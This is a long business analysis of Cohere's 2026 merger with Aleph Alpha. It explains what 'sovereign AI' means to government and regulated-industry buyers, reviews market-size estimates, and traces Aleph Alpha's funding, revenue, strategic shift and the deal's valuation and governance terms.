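# The Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger and competition in sovereign enterprise AI

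## What sovereign AI means and who buys it

Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models for businesses, is combining with Aleph Alpha, a German company that sells AI to public authorities and industry. They announced the plan on 24 April 2026 and signed a binding agreement on 16 September. At the time, the deal still needed regulatory approval and was expected to close later in the year (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Both companies sell "sovereign AI" to governments and regulated industries, which want AI that they control and that no foreign government can access or switch off.

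"Sovereign AI" has no settled definition. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, calls it a catch-all that can mean control over data, the ability to train a leading model from scratch, or only that sensitive information never leaves the country. The vagueness suits governments and companies, which can claim progress without committing to the harder versions. McKinsey's *Sovereign AI* divides the idea into territorial, operational, legal and technological parts, the last meaning ownership of the technology. Buyers want to know whether a system would keep running if its owner withdrew, but they rarely want to own a language model for its own sake.

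### One ministry, four questions

A German ministry might want an assistant to search and summarise confidential files. The assistant would run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a company trains once at great cost and then adapts to many tasks.

The ministry will probably begin by asking that the files stay in Germany. This guarantee is called data residency, and it has to cover more than the files, because officials' questions and the system's logs can reveal as much as the documents. McKinsey's *European Sovereign AI* (2026), a set of slides for a symposium in Cambridge, cites a tender in which the Reserve Bank of India required data, metadata and logs to stay in India. Residency is the easiest kind of sovereignty to supply, since any large American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt can sell it.

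A server in Frankfurt still needs administrators to install updates, answer support calls and hold the passwords. If those people work in Seattle, the files can leave Germany even if the server stays there. The ministry may therefore want security-cleared German staff to operate the system and hold the encryption keys. In France, a joint venture called Bleu takes a similar approach, running American cloud technology under local operational control.

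Jurisdictional control concerns which country's courts and government can give the supplier binding orders. A supplier may have German staff in a German building and still answer to a foreign court. European buyers worry most about the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when the data is stored abroad. Cohere is Canadian, so it is also a foreign company to a German ministry, and the second headquarters it plans in Berlin would not put it beyond the reach of Canadian courts.

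The risk of a supplier withdrawing was rather theoretical until June 2026. That month the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), cut off both models for all customers to comply. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while a few early testers such as Cisco kept a preview version. A ministry whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost it even if its data were stored in Frankfurt and its operators were German citizens.

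This was one order about two models, and an official told Axios that the restriction might end within weeks. It still helped sellers of sovereign AI make their case. "You can absolutely just have access revoked," Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told Nolan, though he has an obvious commercial interest in saying so. Customers can also lose access because a supplier retires a model, raises the price beyond what they can pay, or goes bankrupt. A small sovereign supplier may be more likely to go bankrupt than Microsoft.

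### Four ways to run a model

Where the model runs largely determines how many of these protections the ministry gets. The usual arrangement is an online service shared with thousands of other customers. The model runs on the supplier's machines, and the ministry's software sends each question there over the internet. The ministry buys no hardware, pays for what it uses and gets new models on the day of release. But the supplier handles every document and can change or withdraw the model when it likes.

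In a reserved cloud area, a cloud company owns the machines, but the ministry doesn't share its part of them with anyone. Cohere offers this through Model Vault, an isolated platform for running its models, and also installs models in a section of a cloud that the customer has set aside. The model's developer then doesn't need to see the files. But the cloud company is still involved, and its own government can give it orders. Reserved capacity also costs money on days when nobody uses it.

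The ministry can instead run the model on its own machines. The supplier hands over the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and the software to run them, and the ministry operates the model from then on. It has to buy AI chips and find people who can maintain them and test each update. It also cannot quickly add capacity when all its staff log on at once. "Private deployment" covers both this arrangement and the reserved cloud area.

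An air-gapped site has no connection to outside networks. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere cannot access such an installation remotely or revoke the service. New versions arrive on a physical disk, and when something breaks, the supplier's engineers cannot log in to fix it.

Even an air gap protects only the copy of the model that the ministry already has. The licence can expire, and the supplier can be ordered to withhold the next version. The old model would still summarise files, but it would soon be outdated because models improve within months.

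Open-weight models make customers even less dependent on the supplier. Anyone can download and run them, though the licence may restrict commercial use. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the French developer Mistral has built much of its business on such models, which customers can inspect, adapt and run offline. Chinese companies offer them too, which complicates the idea of sovereignty. A ministry in Berlin could run a Chinese model offline with its own operators and keep its data in the country, and Beijing could not shut the model off. According to Goldman, users are put off by bias in favour of the Chinese government's views. A home-grown supplier therefore has to offer more than a model customers can run themselves, such as support, adaptation to the customer's work, and trust in how it trained the model.

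Almost nobody can have complete AI sovereignty. Deloitte cites Oxford Internet Institute research that found only 34 countries host any public computing capacity for AI, and that American and Chinese companies manage 90 percent of the world's total. *For Most Countries, AI Sovereignty Is an Illusion. Resilience Is Real* (Lang, Langione and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Gomez concedes much of this and argues for alliances in which countries rely on several trusted partners. McKinsey advises sorting the work and buying only as much sovereignty as each part needs. The ministry could then draft its press releases on a shared online service and keep the confidential files on its own machines.

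### The buyers

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, ranks governments as the main buyers of sovereign cloud services, followed by regulated industries and then operators of critical infrastructure such as energy and telecoms. Cohere (2026) named much the same customers when it announced the deal: the public sector, finance, defence, energy, manufacturing, telecommunications and healthcare.

Buyers have different reasons for wanting sovereign AI. Armed forces and intelligence services keep secrets on networks that are not connected to the internet, so they cannot use a shared online service for that work. Tax offices and hospitals hold records that citizens had to hand over. Bank supervisors ask what would happen if an important supplier failed. Power companies and telephone networks have to keep working in a crisis, including one with the country their software comes from.

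Some of this is required by law. McKinsey's slides list a 2019 Spanish decree that forbids storing electoral, population, tax and national health data outside the EU. They also list NIS2, an EU directive that requires risk management, incident reporting and recovery plans, and two national schemes for vetting cloud providers, C5 in Germany and SecNumCloud in France. The Spanish decree concerns location, so an American company with servers in Madrid can satisfy it. NIS2 covers how carefully an operator works, whatever its nationality. A supplier can therefore comply with much European regulation without answering the ministry's last two questions, which is why governments have begun to write criteria for sovereignty itself.

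McKinsey found that sovereignty alone rarely makes a company change suppliers. Companies still choose on price, performance and reliability. Respondents to its survey of 300 executives, investors and officials thought sovereign products were 10 to 30 percent more expensive than global ones, and moving to a sovereign system typically takes three to four years. In the same survey, 71 percent called sovereign AI an "existential concern" or a "strategic imperative" for their organisation, but these answers seem a weaker guide to sales, since respondents can call something strategic without committing to buy it. Companies' reluctance to switch also explains why suppliers court governments as anchor customers, large early buyers whose orders bring steady income and persuade others to follow.

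### The sellers

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build some of the world's most capable AI models. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that rent out computing power and sell access to their own and other companies' models. Google belongs in both groups. The hyperscalers start from a very strong position in Europe. European providers' share of the continent's cloud market fell from about 27 percent in 2017 to roughly half that in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group figures that McKinsey reproduces.

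Cohere and Mistral are second-tier developers. They train their own foundation models, but with far less money and computing power than the frontier labs, and their models are less capable. Goldman writes that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with the American leaders. Both companies' selling point is their location. Riehl calls them the only leading AI labs outside the United States and China, which may matter more than slightly higher benchmark scores to a customer who wants a supplier with neither government behind it.

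### How large is the market?

Citing McKinsey, Cohere wrote in its announcement of the deal that the market for AI services would pass $1 trillion a year, with sovereign needs "representing nearly $600B of that total". ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse* repeated the figure as $600 billion out of $1 trillion by 2030. A reader would conclude that about 60 percent of spending on AI services will go to sovereign products.

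McKinsey made a weaker claim. Its March 2026 report estimated that sovereignty requirements "could" influence 30 to 40 percent of AI spending, a market of some $500 billion to $600 billion by 2030. An earlier McKinsey post, *The sovereign AI agenda*, put the total at $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Thirty to forty percent of that is $390 billion to $600 billion, and reaching $600 billion requires the high end of both ranges. The post's only source for the sovereign portion is McKinsey's own model, so outsiders cannot check it.

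The estimate is also very broad. McKinsey's slides break it down:

| Layer | Demand in 2025, $ billion | Demand in 2030, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and computing | 100–160 | 250–280 |
| Applications | 30–40 | 150–180 |
| Platforms, models and data | 6–8 | 100–140 |

Nearly half of the 2030 total is infrastructure, which model developers don't sell. The layer that includes models makes up less than a quarter, and it would have to grow by 77 percent a year to reach that size. According to a footnote, the figures are estimates of demand, not of the revenue that sovereign suppliers will collect.

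Gartner uses a much narrower category, spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure, which is rented computing power and storage for any work, whether or not it involves AI. It forecasts $80 billion for 2026, up 36 percent from 2025. China accounts for $47 billion of that, and a Canadian-German company has little prospect of selling there. Europe accounts for $12.6 billion, which Gartner expects to reach $23 billion in 2027. Gartner's worldwide total for 2025 is $59 billion, well below the $100 billion or more that McKinsey estimates for sovereign AI infrastructure alone. The definitions differ too much to use either figure as evidence against the other, but Gartner's is closer to what customers spend today.

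Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Mistral are private companies, so outsiders must judge them by the few figures that become public. One is annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese news item, gives $240 million for Cohere, or about $20 million a month. ARR differs from the revenue earned in a year because a big subscription signed in December raises ARR immediately but adds very little to that year's revenue.

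The other is the valuation that investors agree on when they put in money. A pre-money valuation is what the company is worth before the new investment, and a post-money valuation includes it. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at €21 billion post-money, so its investors valued the existing business at €18 billion and bought a seventh of the company. Headlines often leave out which valuation they mean. *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value* (Dina, 2026) reported on Cohere's own round in October. Investors putting in C$7 billion would get about 16 percent of the company if C$35.7 billion is the pre-money valuation, and almost 20 percent if it is post-money.

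## Aleph Alpha before the merger

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 to build large AI models in Europe. The company raised €5.3 million in January 2021 and €23 million that July, according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha*. Wikipedia's *Aleph Alpha* says customers could already give its models a mix of text and pictures that year. In April 2022 the company released Luminous, a model that handled text and images in five languages.

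ChatGPT appeared seven months later, and German politicians wanted a domestic equivalent. *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (Bergen, 2024) describes how Andrulis was soon meeting Chancellor Olaf Scholz frequently and appearing beside the economy minister, Robert Habeck. The company had about 60 employees. Its first investor, Ludwig Ensthaler of 468 Capital, remembered seeing Andrulis on the cover of the business newspaper Handelsblatt, under a headline saying all of Europe should hope for his success, and wondering if it was a joke.

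### The $500 million round

In November 2023, Aleph Alpha announced it had raised more than $500 million. The lead investors were Bosch Ventures, Schwarz Group (the retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland) and Innovation Park Artificial Intelligence (Ipai), an AI campus in Heilbronn. Many news outlets reported the sum as an ordinary funding round, in which investors pay cash for shares.

In June 2024, the German journalist Thomas Knüwer questioned the $500 million figure given for Aleph Alpha's investment package. A month later the company gave a breakdown, reproduced in The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha breaks down $500 million investment package* (2024). Investors paid €110 million for shares, less than a quarter of the €470 million total. Another €300 million was research funding, and the remaining €60 million was promised orders, which the company would still have to fulfil to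 earn the money.

According to Bergen, the research money was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind Schwarz Group. It averages €30 million a year. The grant went to a separate company, Aleph Alpha Research, owned by a non-profit foundation linked to Ipai, so it could pay for scientists but not for a sales force. Aleph Alpha has an exclusive licence to sell the research results. Osborne Clarke, a law firm that advised on the round, says Aleph Alpha would also transfer large parts of its language model to the non-profit for non-commercial research.

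The filed accounts support the equity figure. Aleph Alpha's group balance sheet, *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, shows a capital reserve of €138.5 million at the end of 2024. This is roughly what shareholders have paid in, and the two early rounds plus €110 million come to €138.3 million. Press totals still range from $126 million in Deutscher (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, to $533 million in Patience (2026), *Cohere Acquires Aleph Alpha*. The higher figure includes the whole headline sum.

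Aleph Alpha never disclosed a valuation. Knüwer's source said that about $100 million had bought about 20 percent of the shares, implying a valuation of around $500 million. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* gives €2.7 billion after the same round. The lower valuation is much more plausible, because €110 million would have bought only 4 percent at the higher one, and Schwarz and Bosch alone held about 20 percent between them by January 2026.

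### Revenue and losses

Aleph Alpha's revenue in 2023 was €945,000, according to Sifted's *Aleph Alpha’s 2023 financial results show sales doubled but losses are up* (2024), and the company confirmed the figures. In the table below, the results for 2022 and 2023 come from Sifted, and those for 2024 and 2025 come from the group accounts. The 2023 target also comes from Sifted, though Bergen puts it at €5.9 million. The later targets come from investor documents that Bloomberg saw.

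| Year | Revenue, € million | Loss, € million | Revenue target, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.4 | 8.3 | not known |
| 2023 | 0.9 | 18.9 | 5.5 |
| 2024 | 31.0 | 2.1 | 20 |
| 2025 | 41.5 | 34.1 | 70 |

Aleph Alpha's revenue grew about 33-fold in 2024 and beat the target by more than half. It's hard to tell how much of the growth came from winning new customers, because investors had promised €60 million of orders and the income statement doesn't separate their purchases from anyone else's. Revenue for 2024 and 2025 together was €72.5 million, so most of it could have come from those orders. Andrulis told Bergen in September 2024 that the company had "30 to 40" customers and did 90 to 95 percent of its business in Germany.

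The small loss in 2024 also makes Aleph Alpha's finances look a little better than they were, because the company booked €9.5 million of other operating income, which almost disappeared the following year, and earned €3.8 million in interest. In 2025 revenue rose by a third, but staff costs rose from €13 million to €32 million, spending on outside services rose from €9.8 million to €16 million, and the company lost 82 cents for every euro of sales.

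### Leaving the model race

Around the end of August 2024, Aleph Alpha announced a new strategy built on PhariaAI, which it called an "operating system for generative AI". PhariaAI is a layer of software between a language model and the people who use it. It lets a company or public authority connect AI tools to its own documents and ways of working, and the model can come from Aleph Alpha or a rival. Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform OpenAI and Meta, but it kept training models and released one called Kolibri in autumn 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

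Andrulis said that having a European language model was "not sufficient as a business model" and didn't justify the investment. He argued that his richest competitors do not need to earn a return on their models (Sifted, *It's not hard to wire a lot of money to Nvidia*, 2024). A start-up must earn one quickly because each model is soon out of date. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong new model, he said that models celebrated six months earlier were "worth zero" (Sifted, *Aleph Alpha raised $500m then ditched the AI race. What comes next?*, 2025).

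Andrulis also warned that Mistral might regret raising so much. Venture investors are often entitled to get their money back before other shareholders when a company is sold, and he thought Mistral could owe a billion in such claims before it found a way to make money. Mistral's investors don't seem very worried, given its latest valuation.

Aleph Alpha's investors disagreed about the change. Andre Retterath of the venture firm Earlybird, who chaired the board, argued that business customers need specialised models more than powerful ones, and Earlybird bought more shares. 468 Capital, Andrulis's first backer, and Lakestar, another early investor, sold their stakes.

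### A civil service assistant in Baden-Württemberg

Aleph Alpha's home state, Baden-Württemberg, was its showcase customer. In May 2023 the state government's innovation lab presented F13, a text assistant for civil servants that it was developing with the company (Nemitz, 2023, *Integration of artificial intelligence in the administration of Baden-Württemberg*). Officials could use it to summarise documents, do research and draft text.

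A new version of F13 went live on 25 July 2024 as a private deployment in the state's own data centre. In its launch statement, Aleph Alpha (2024) called F13 a sovereign assistant and promised that administrations across Germany would get its functions from September. STACKIT, Schwarz Group's cloud business, would host that service. But even then, according to Bergen, one part of the system ran on Aleph Alpha's model and another on Mistral's.

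Aleph Alpha later added a note to its statement saying that it and Baden-Württemberg had "decided to go different ways" and that it no longer worked on F13. They had split by August 2025, when the government of neighbouring Rhineland-Palatinate described the separation in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, 2025). Baden-Württemberg's lab turned F13 into an open-source project that can run on various models, while Aleph Alpha built a separate product, the Pharia Government Assistant.

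F13 remained in use without its first supplier. In July 2026, the state government reported in *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026) that the whole administration, teachers and the police were using it. Development had cost €755,000 in 2024 and €1.2 million in 2025. The government compared this with the most common commercial product, which would cost €1.34 million a month for the administration's 51,500 workstations, at about €26 each.

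That comparison favours F13 because it sets the state's development costs against a full licence fee and leaves out what partners elsewhere in Germany spend on the shared code. The government also counted workstations and gave no number of active users, so F13 may be available on many workstations where nobody uses it.

Other states did not follow with orders for Aleph Alpha. Rhineland-Palatinate bought LLMoin, an assistant already in use in Hamburg, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud. The state started with a pilot in which officials were not supposed to process personal data. Hesse developed its own assistant, AI Gude, and planned to test it with about 1,000 employees, according to a question in the state parliament. Aleph Alpha developed an assistant for other administrations, which STACKIT's *GovTech AI Assistant for public administration* lists as currently unavailable.

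Baden-Württemberg's government counts independence from any supplier among F13's advantages. The government can change the model and run the system itself, which is much of what a buyer of sovereign AI wants. Aleph Alpha's best-known customer could therefore easily do without it. The company probably lost little direct income, since the state's entire development bill for 2024 equalled less than 3 percent of the company's revenue. The Federal Employment Agency was a much larger prospect, with plans to spend €19 million, according to heise online's *Federal Employment Agency plans to spend 19 million euros on AI*.

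### Schwarz Group moves in

In July 2025 Aleph Alpha (2025) appointed Reto Spörri as co-chief executive alongside Andrulis. Spörri came from Schwarz Group, where he had run Lidl's online business. Ilhan Scheer joined from Accenture to lead growth. Andrulis stepped down as co-chief executive in October, and Spörri and Scheer took over management.

Aleph Alpha said that Andrulis would chair the board and support the team "with full energy". heise online's *Upheaval at Aleph Alpha* noted that the press release didn't quote him about leaving. It also cited a Handelsblatt report that Spörri would still be paid by Schwarz Group on top of his new salary. By January 2026 Andrulis had given up the chairmanship as well, and the company planned to cut 50 of its 350 jobs, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks restructuring.

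Schwarz Group then agreed to buy Bosch's shares. Before the purchase, Schwarz Group held just under 14 percent and Bosch around 6 percent, according to heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*, and both had veto rights on certain issues. Andrulis remained the largest shareholder with 28 percent, but no longer had a role in the company.

Schwarz's influence went well beyond its shares. Its companies used Aleph Alpha's software to write and compare contracts, its cloud business was a partner in selling to the public sector, and the Dieter Schwarz Foundation paid for the research. People in the industry had speculated for months that Schwarz would buy all of Aleph Alpha. In April 2026 it financially backed the merger with Cohere instead.

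### Why the company fell short

Lack of capital explains Aleph Alpha's retreat from large models. A month after it sold €110 million of shares, Mistral raised €385 million, and Mistral raised more the following year. But Aleph Alpha had not run out of money. It had €92.8 million in the bank at the end of 2024 and €67.8 million a year later, enough to last more than two and a half years if its cash kept falling at the 2025 rate. According to Bergen's sources, it had also turned down an offer of finance from Intel. Andrulis declined to comment on the offer, but said he preferred a deal that did not oblige the company to buy computing power from investors.

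Some blame Aleph Alpha's difficulties on slow customers. Thomas Odenwald, who spent four months as a vice president there, told Bergen that many German businesses are bad at taking risks and deciding quickly. The public sector was also slow: F13 took 14 months to go from its first presentation to the launch of the new version. Still, the states did adopt AI assistants. Rhineland-Palatinate bought one built on an American model, and Baden-Württemberg and Hesse developed their own. Aleph Alpha seems to have struggled more because each authority chose its own solution than because authorities waited.

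The evidence that Aleph Alpha's models were weak is stronger, though much of it is second-hand. HPE claimed in *Sovereign and trustworthy AI is at the core of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's investment in Aleph Alpha* (2023) that benchmarks had proved Luminous equal to the world's leading language models, but HPE had just bought shares and had reason to praise the company. By mid-2024 several German media outlets were reporting that customers were unhappy with Luminous, and Aussiedlerbote's *German AI hope bursts dreams*, a translated news report, relayed talk that the technology was outdated. Bergen found that Luminous had received no notable updates while Mistral released several. Perhaps the most telling evidence is that Baden-Württemberg, a friendly customer with political reasons to prefer the local product, used a Mistral model for part of F13. Patience, an industry analyst, also sees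 the turn to PhariaAI as partly an admission that the company's models could not keep up.

Weak models and lack of money are hard to separate, because better models would have cost more. The decision to focus on Germany was more clearly the company's own. Former employees told Bergen that Andrulis concentrated sales on German businesses and agencies despite an internal push to expand abroad. Andrulis replied that expansion was on the "road map" but that "we cannot disappoint our German partners". The German-speaking countries account for less than a third of Europe's projected spending on computing and software, so the choice left out most of the European market. People close to the company also complained of slow decisions, and several insiders said its leaders debated whether to launch a chatbot around the time of the 2023 funding round.

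The turn to software is harder to judge. It spared Aleph Alpha the cost of competing with OpenAI, and revenue rose. But in 2025, the first full year of the new strategy, the company missed its sales target by about 40 percent, and its costs grew twice as fast as its revenue. PhariaAI also had to compete with systems that customers could build from open-source parts, as Baden-Württemberg had done. Aleph Alpha still lacked a leading model of its own to run on its software, and Patience considers it a natural complement to Cohere for that reason.

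## The merger agreement between Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and Aleph Alpha had reportedly been negotiating since the beginning of 2026. According to heise's *A political marriage?*, which summarises a Handelsblatt report from before the announcement, Germany's digital ministry lobbied for the deal and the government intended to become a key customer of the new company.

Canada and Germany already had agreements that the deal could fit into. They announced a Digital Alliance focused on AI and sovereignty in December 2025 and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026. *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (Government of Canada, 2026) presents the latter as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, argued that the Cohere deal proved the Digital Alliance was more than words (Hemmadi,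 2026, *Cohere's Aleph Alpha deal sets the stage*).

Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, joined the companies' executives in Berlin on 24 April to present the deal. It was still a plan that needed approval from shareholders and "competent authorities", according to the joint press release, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Hemmadi reported that the two companies planned to spend the next few months "digging down into the code". In late August the news service Tagesspiegel Background reported that the companies would soon finalise the deal, according to the German news item *Bericht* (2026). On 16 September Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, announced the binding agreement on stage at All In, an AI conference in Montréal that had chosen Germany as its country of the year.

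### Why it is really a purchase

Cohere's shareholders will reportedly own 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's 10 percent, although the companies call the deal a merger or a "business combination". *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push* (Hemmadi, 2026) attributes these figures to Handelsblatt. In effect, Aleph Alpha's owners will exchange their company for the 10 percent stake. If all shares carry equal votes, they could not block an ordinary decision even if they all voted together.

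The merged company keeps Cohere's name and chief executive. According to Riehl, a source familiar with the deal said in April that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha. heise's *AI Collaboration* concluded from the Berlin press conference that the Canadians would "clearly have the say".

Calling the deal a merger was probably easier for everyone. Wildberger would have struggled to promote German digital sovereignty while announcing that a foreign company had bought Germany's best-known AI developer. Gomez also had reason to avoid the word "acquisition". In June 2025 he said that Cohere was "not for sale" and added, "I think acquisition is failure" (BetaKit's *Cohere exec pledges AI firm will stay Canadian-headquartered amid merger reports*). He was talking about Cohere, but the remark would be awkward for Aleph Alpha's staff if their company were described as acquired.

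Before the companies announced the merger, the Conservative MP Raquel Dancho asked Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, whether Cohere could commit to staying Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada. Dancho pointed out that the federal government had awarded Cohere up to C$240 million to buy computing power. Pineau told the parliamentary committee that it wasn't her role to comment, but promised on X the next day that Cohere would "always remain headquartered here". Her post didn't mention ownership, but Cohere later said it would remain Canadian-owned as well. Giving Aleph Alpha's shareholders only 10 percent makes the ownership promise fairly easy to keep, though it also depends on who owns the other 90 percent and who invests later.

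### What 10 percent is worth

The Financial Times reported in April that the combined company would be worth around $20 billion, a figure that Fortune and others repeated. At that valuation, the 10 percent stake held by Aleph Alpha's shareholders would be worth about $2 billion, and the 90 percent held by Cohere's about $18 billion.

Cohere's last known valuation before the deal was $7 billion, in September 2025. Seven months later, its shareholders' part of the new company would be worth more than two and a half times that. Deutscher takes the rise from $7 billion to $20 billion as a sign that investors expect the merger to produce a lot of growth. That may be partly true, but Aleph Alpha accounts for only $2 billion of the $13 billion increase. Most of the rise must come from a higher opinion of Cohere itself or from optimism about sovereign AI in general.

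Two figures are in circulation for Aleph Alpha's 2023 valuation: about $500 million and €2.7 billion. A valuation of $2 billion is four times the lower figure, but at the higher one, shareholders would have lost more than a third of their money on paper. The lower figure seems more likely. If it is correct, Aleph Alpha's owners did surprisingly well, given that the company had just missed its sales target by about 40 percent.

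However, they did well only on paper. If they were paid in Cohere shares, as the split suggests, those shares are worth $2 billion only if Cohere is worth what newspapers have reported. The 90/10 split sets the value of one company relative to the other, not the dollar value of either. At the $7 billion valuation that investors accepted for Cohere in 2025, the same split makes Aleph Alpha worth one-ninth of that, or about $780 million.

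The $20 billion might also include money that the company had not yet raised. The April announcement included a promise from Schwarz Group of €500 million, about $600 million at the time, for Cohere's next funding round. By September, the Globe and Mail reported that the round could reach $3 billion. The 90–10 split covers only the existing shareholders, so if the $20 billion is a post-money valuation, the new money must be subtracted before they divide the rest.

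| What the valuation assumes | Value to divide, $ billion | Cohere's shareholders, $ billion | Aleph Alpha's shareholders, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion before any new money | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| $20 billion including $600 million of new money | 19.4 | 17.5 | 1.9 |
| $20 billion including $3 billion of new money | 17.0 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| Cohere still worth $7 billion | 7.8 | 7.0 | 0.8 |

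The first three rows are close together, so whether $20 billion is a realistic price matters much more than what it includes. In April, no completed funding round had tested that price. Cohere sought funding at a higher valuation in October.

Revenue is another way to judge the split. Aleph Alpha had revenue of €41.5 million in 2025, or about $50 million at the exchange rate used in the April announcement, while Cohere reported $240 million of annual recurring revenue. Aleph Alpha would therefore bring about 17 percent of the combined total but get 10 percent of the shares. The deal values Aleph Alpha at about 40 times its revenue and Cohere at 75 times. The comparison is rough because Cohere's figure is recurring revenue, and a growing company usually earns less over the year than that figure suggests. Correcting for this would make Aleph Alpha's share of revenue larger.

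The discount was reasonable because Aleph Alpha was making heavy losses, sold almost entirely in Germany and may have depended on orders from its own investors. Cohere also had a stronger negotiating position, since Aleph Alpha had announced no new outside financing since November 2023.

### Who runs the company, and from where

Cohere plans to have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and to keep Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office as a research centre. In its September announcement, Cohere said the deal would bring its workforce to more than 1,000. Gomez had promised in Berlin that Aleph Alpha would grow as part of Cohere, which would reverse the job cuts it planned in January.

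Two Aleph Alpha managers get senior jobs when the deal closes. Ilhan Scheer, its co-chief executive, becomes chief operating officer and will run the merged company's day-to-day organisation worldwide. Samuel Weinbach, who founded Aleph Alpha with Jonas Andrulis, becomes chief research officer. These are important positions for a company whose owners get only a tenth of the shares. Reto Spörri, the other co-chief executive, who came from Schwarz Group, gets neither job. It's less clear how Weinbach will divide the work with Pineau, who ran Meta's network of AI laboratories before joining Cohere.

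Accounts in April described the company's headquarters differently. heise reported that the headquarters would stay in Toronto, and Hemmadi that the company would be headquartered in Canada, while Patience described dual headquarters. These accounts may be compatible, because a company can call two offices headquarters while having one legal seat. The legal seat matters more to a German ministry than the name on the Berlin office, because it helps determine which courts can give the parent company orders. Ownership of the models is also relevant. According to BetaKit, a source told the Globe and Mail that Cohere's core presence and intellectual property would probably remain in Canada.

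Cohere mostly seems to be buying people and contacts. Pineau told Hemmadi that Cohere could have sold to Germans from Canada, but that it needs engineers in each new market to adapt systems for customers. She called buying Aleph Alpha "a much faster way to scale". Gomez also mentioned Aleph Alpha's experience with small language models and European languages, and its access to European authorities. The German armed forces already use Aleph Alpha's technology. Pineau said in April that it was too early to say whether Cohere would keep that technology, so Aleph Alpha's customers could not yet know which products Cohere would keep.

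The status of Aleph Alpha Research, a separate company, is also unclear. As of 2024, a non-profit foundation owned it and Aleph Alpha only had a licence to sell its results, so buying Aleph Alpha would not automatically give Cohere ownership of the research company. The April announcement includes praise for Aleph Alpha's research but no mention of this arrangement.

### The governance safeguards

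In its press release for the September agreement, Cohere promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". It is not clear what these safeguards are.

The German government's demands before the April announcement give some idea of what they might cover. According to heise's summary of the Handelsblatt report, Berlin pressed for some of the development work to take place in Germany. It also wanted the company to use data centres and clouds under European jurisdiction that no third country could access. At the Berlin press conference, the companies and ministers gave assurances that Cohere would take European wishes about sovereignty into account, but heise noted that no standardised rules for this existed yet.

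The value of the safeguards depends on who can enforce them. If they are only promised in a press release, a later chief executive can drop them and face only bad publicity. A ministry that wrote them into its contract could sue or cancel if, for example, Cohere moved support staff out of Germany. But the contract would protect only that ministry, and only until it expired.

The German state would have more power if it attached conditions to its approval of the purchase, since it could then punish a breach. It could also hold a "golden share", which would let it veto certain decisions, such as moving the research centre or selling the German business. Cohere could also put its European business into a German subsidiary with its own directors and its own copy of the models. That might keep the service running during a dispute with the parent company, though the subsidiary would still depend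 on Cohere for new models. There is no evidence that the companies chose any of these arrangements.

None of them would fully protect a German customer if a Canadian court or minister ordered Cohere to stop supplying it, which is the risk that worries sovereign buyers most. A contract signed in Berlin would not entitle Cohere to refuse the order. A German subsidiary with its own copy of the models would be in the best position to continue the service, but it would still have to follow its Canadian parent's orders unless its directors had the right to disobey.

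Politics also limits how strong the safeguards can be, because Cohere promised Canadians that it would stay Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada. Any right that let Berlin overrule the company on an important decision would weaken that promise, and Canadian politicians would presumably object. The safeguards may therefore be fairly modest commitments about where staff and data are located. It is also unclear whether the company counts as European, since the EU's planned cloud law defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, according to Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*.

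### Schwarz Group's several roles

heise thought the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz Digits, Schwarz Group's technology division. Schwarz was already one of Aleph Alpha's main shareholders, with about 20 percent after it bought Bosch's stake, and it sat on the supervisory board. It also used Aleph Alpha's software throughout its own business. In the merger it became a financier of Cohere and the owner of STACKIT, the cloud service on which Cohere will offer its sovereign products. The announcement calls STACKIT the "technical backbone" of the project.

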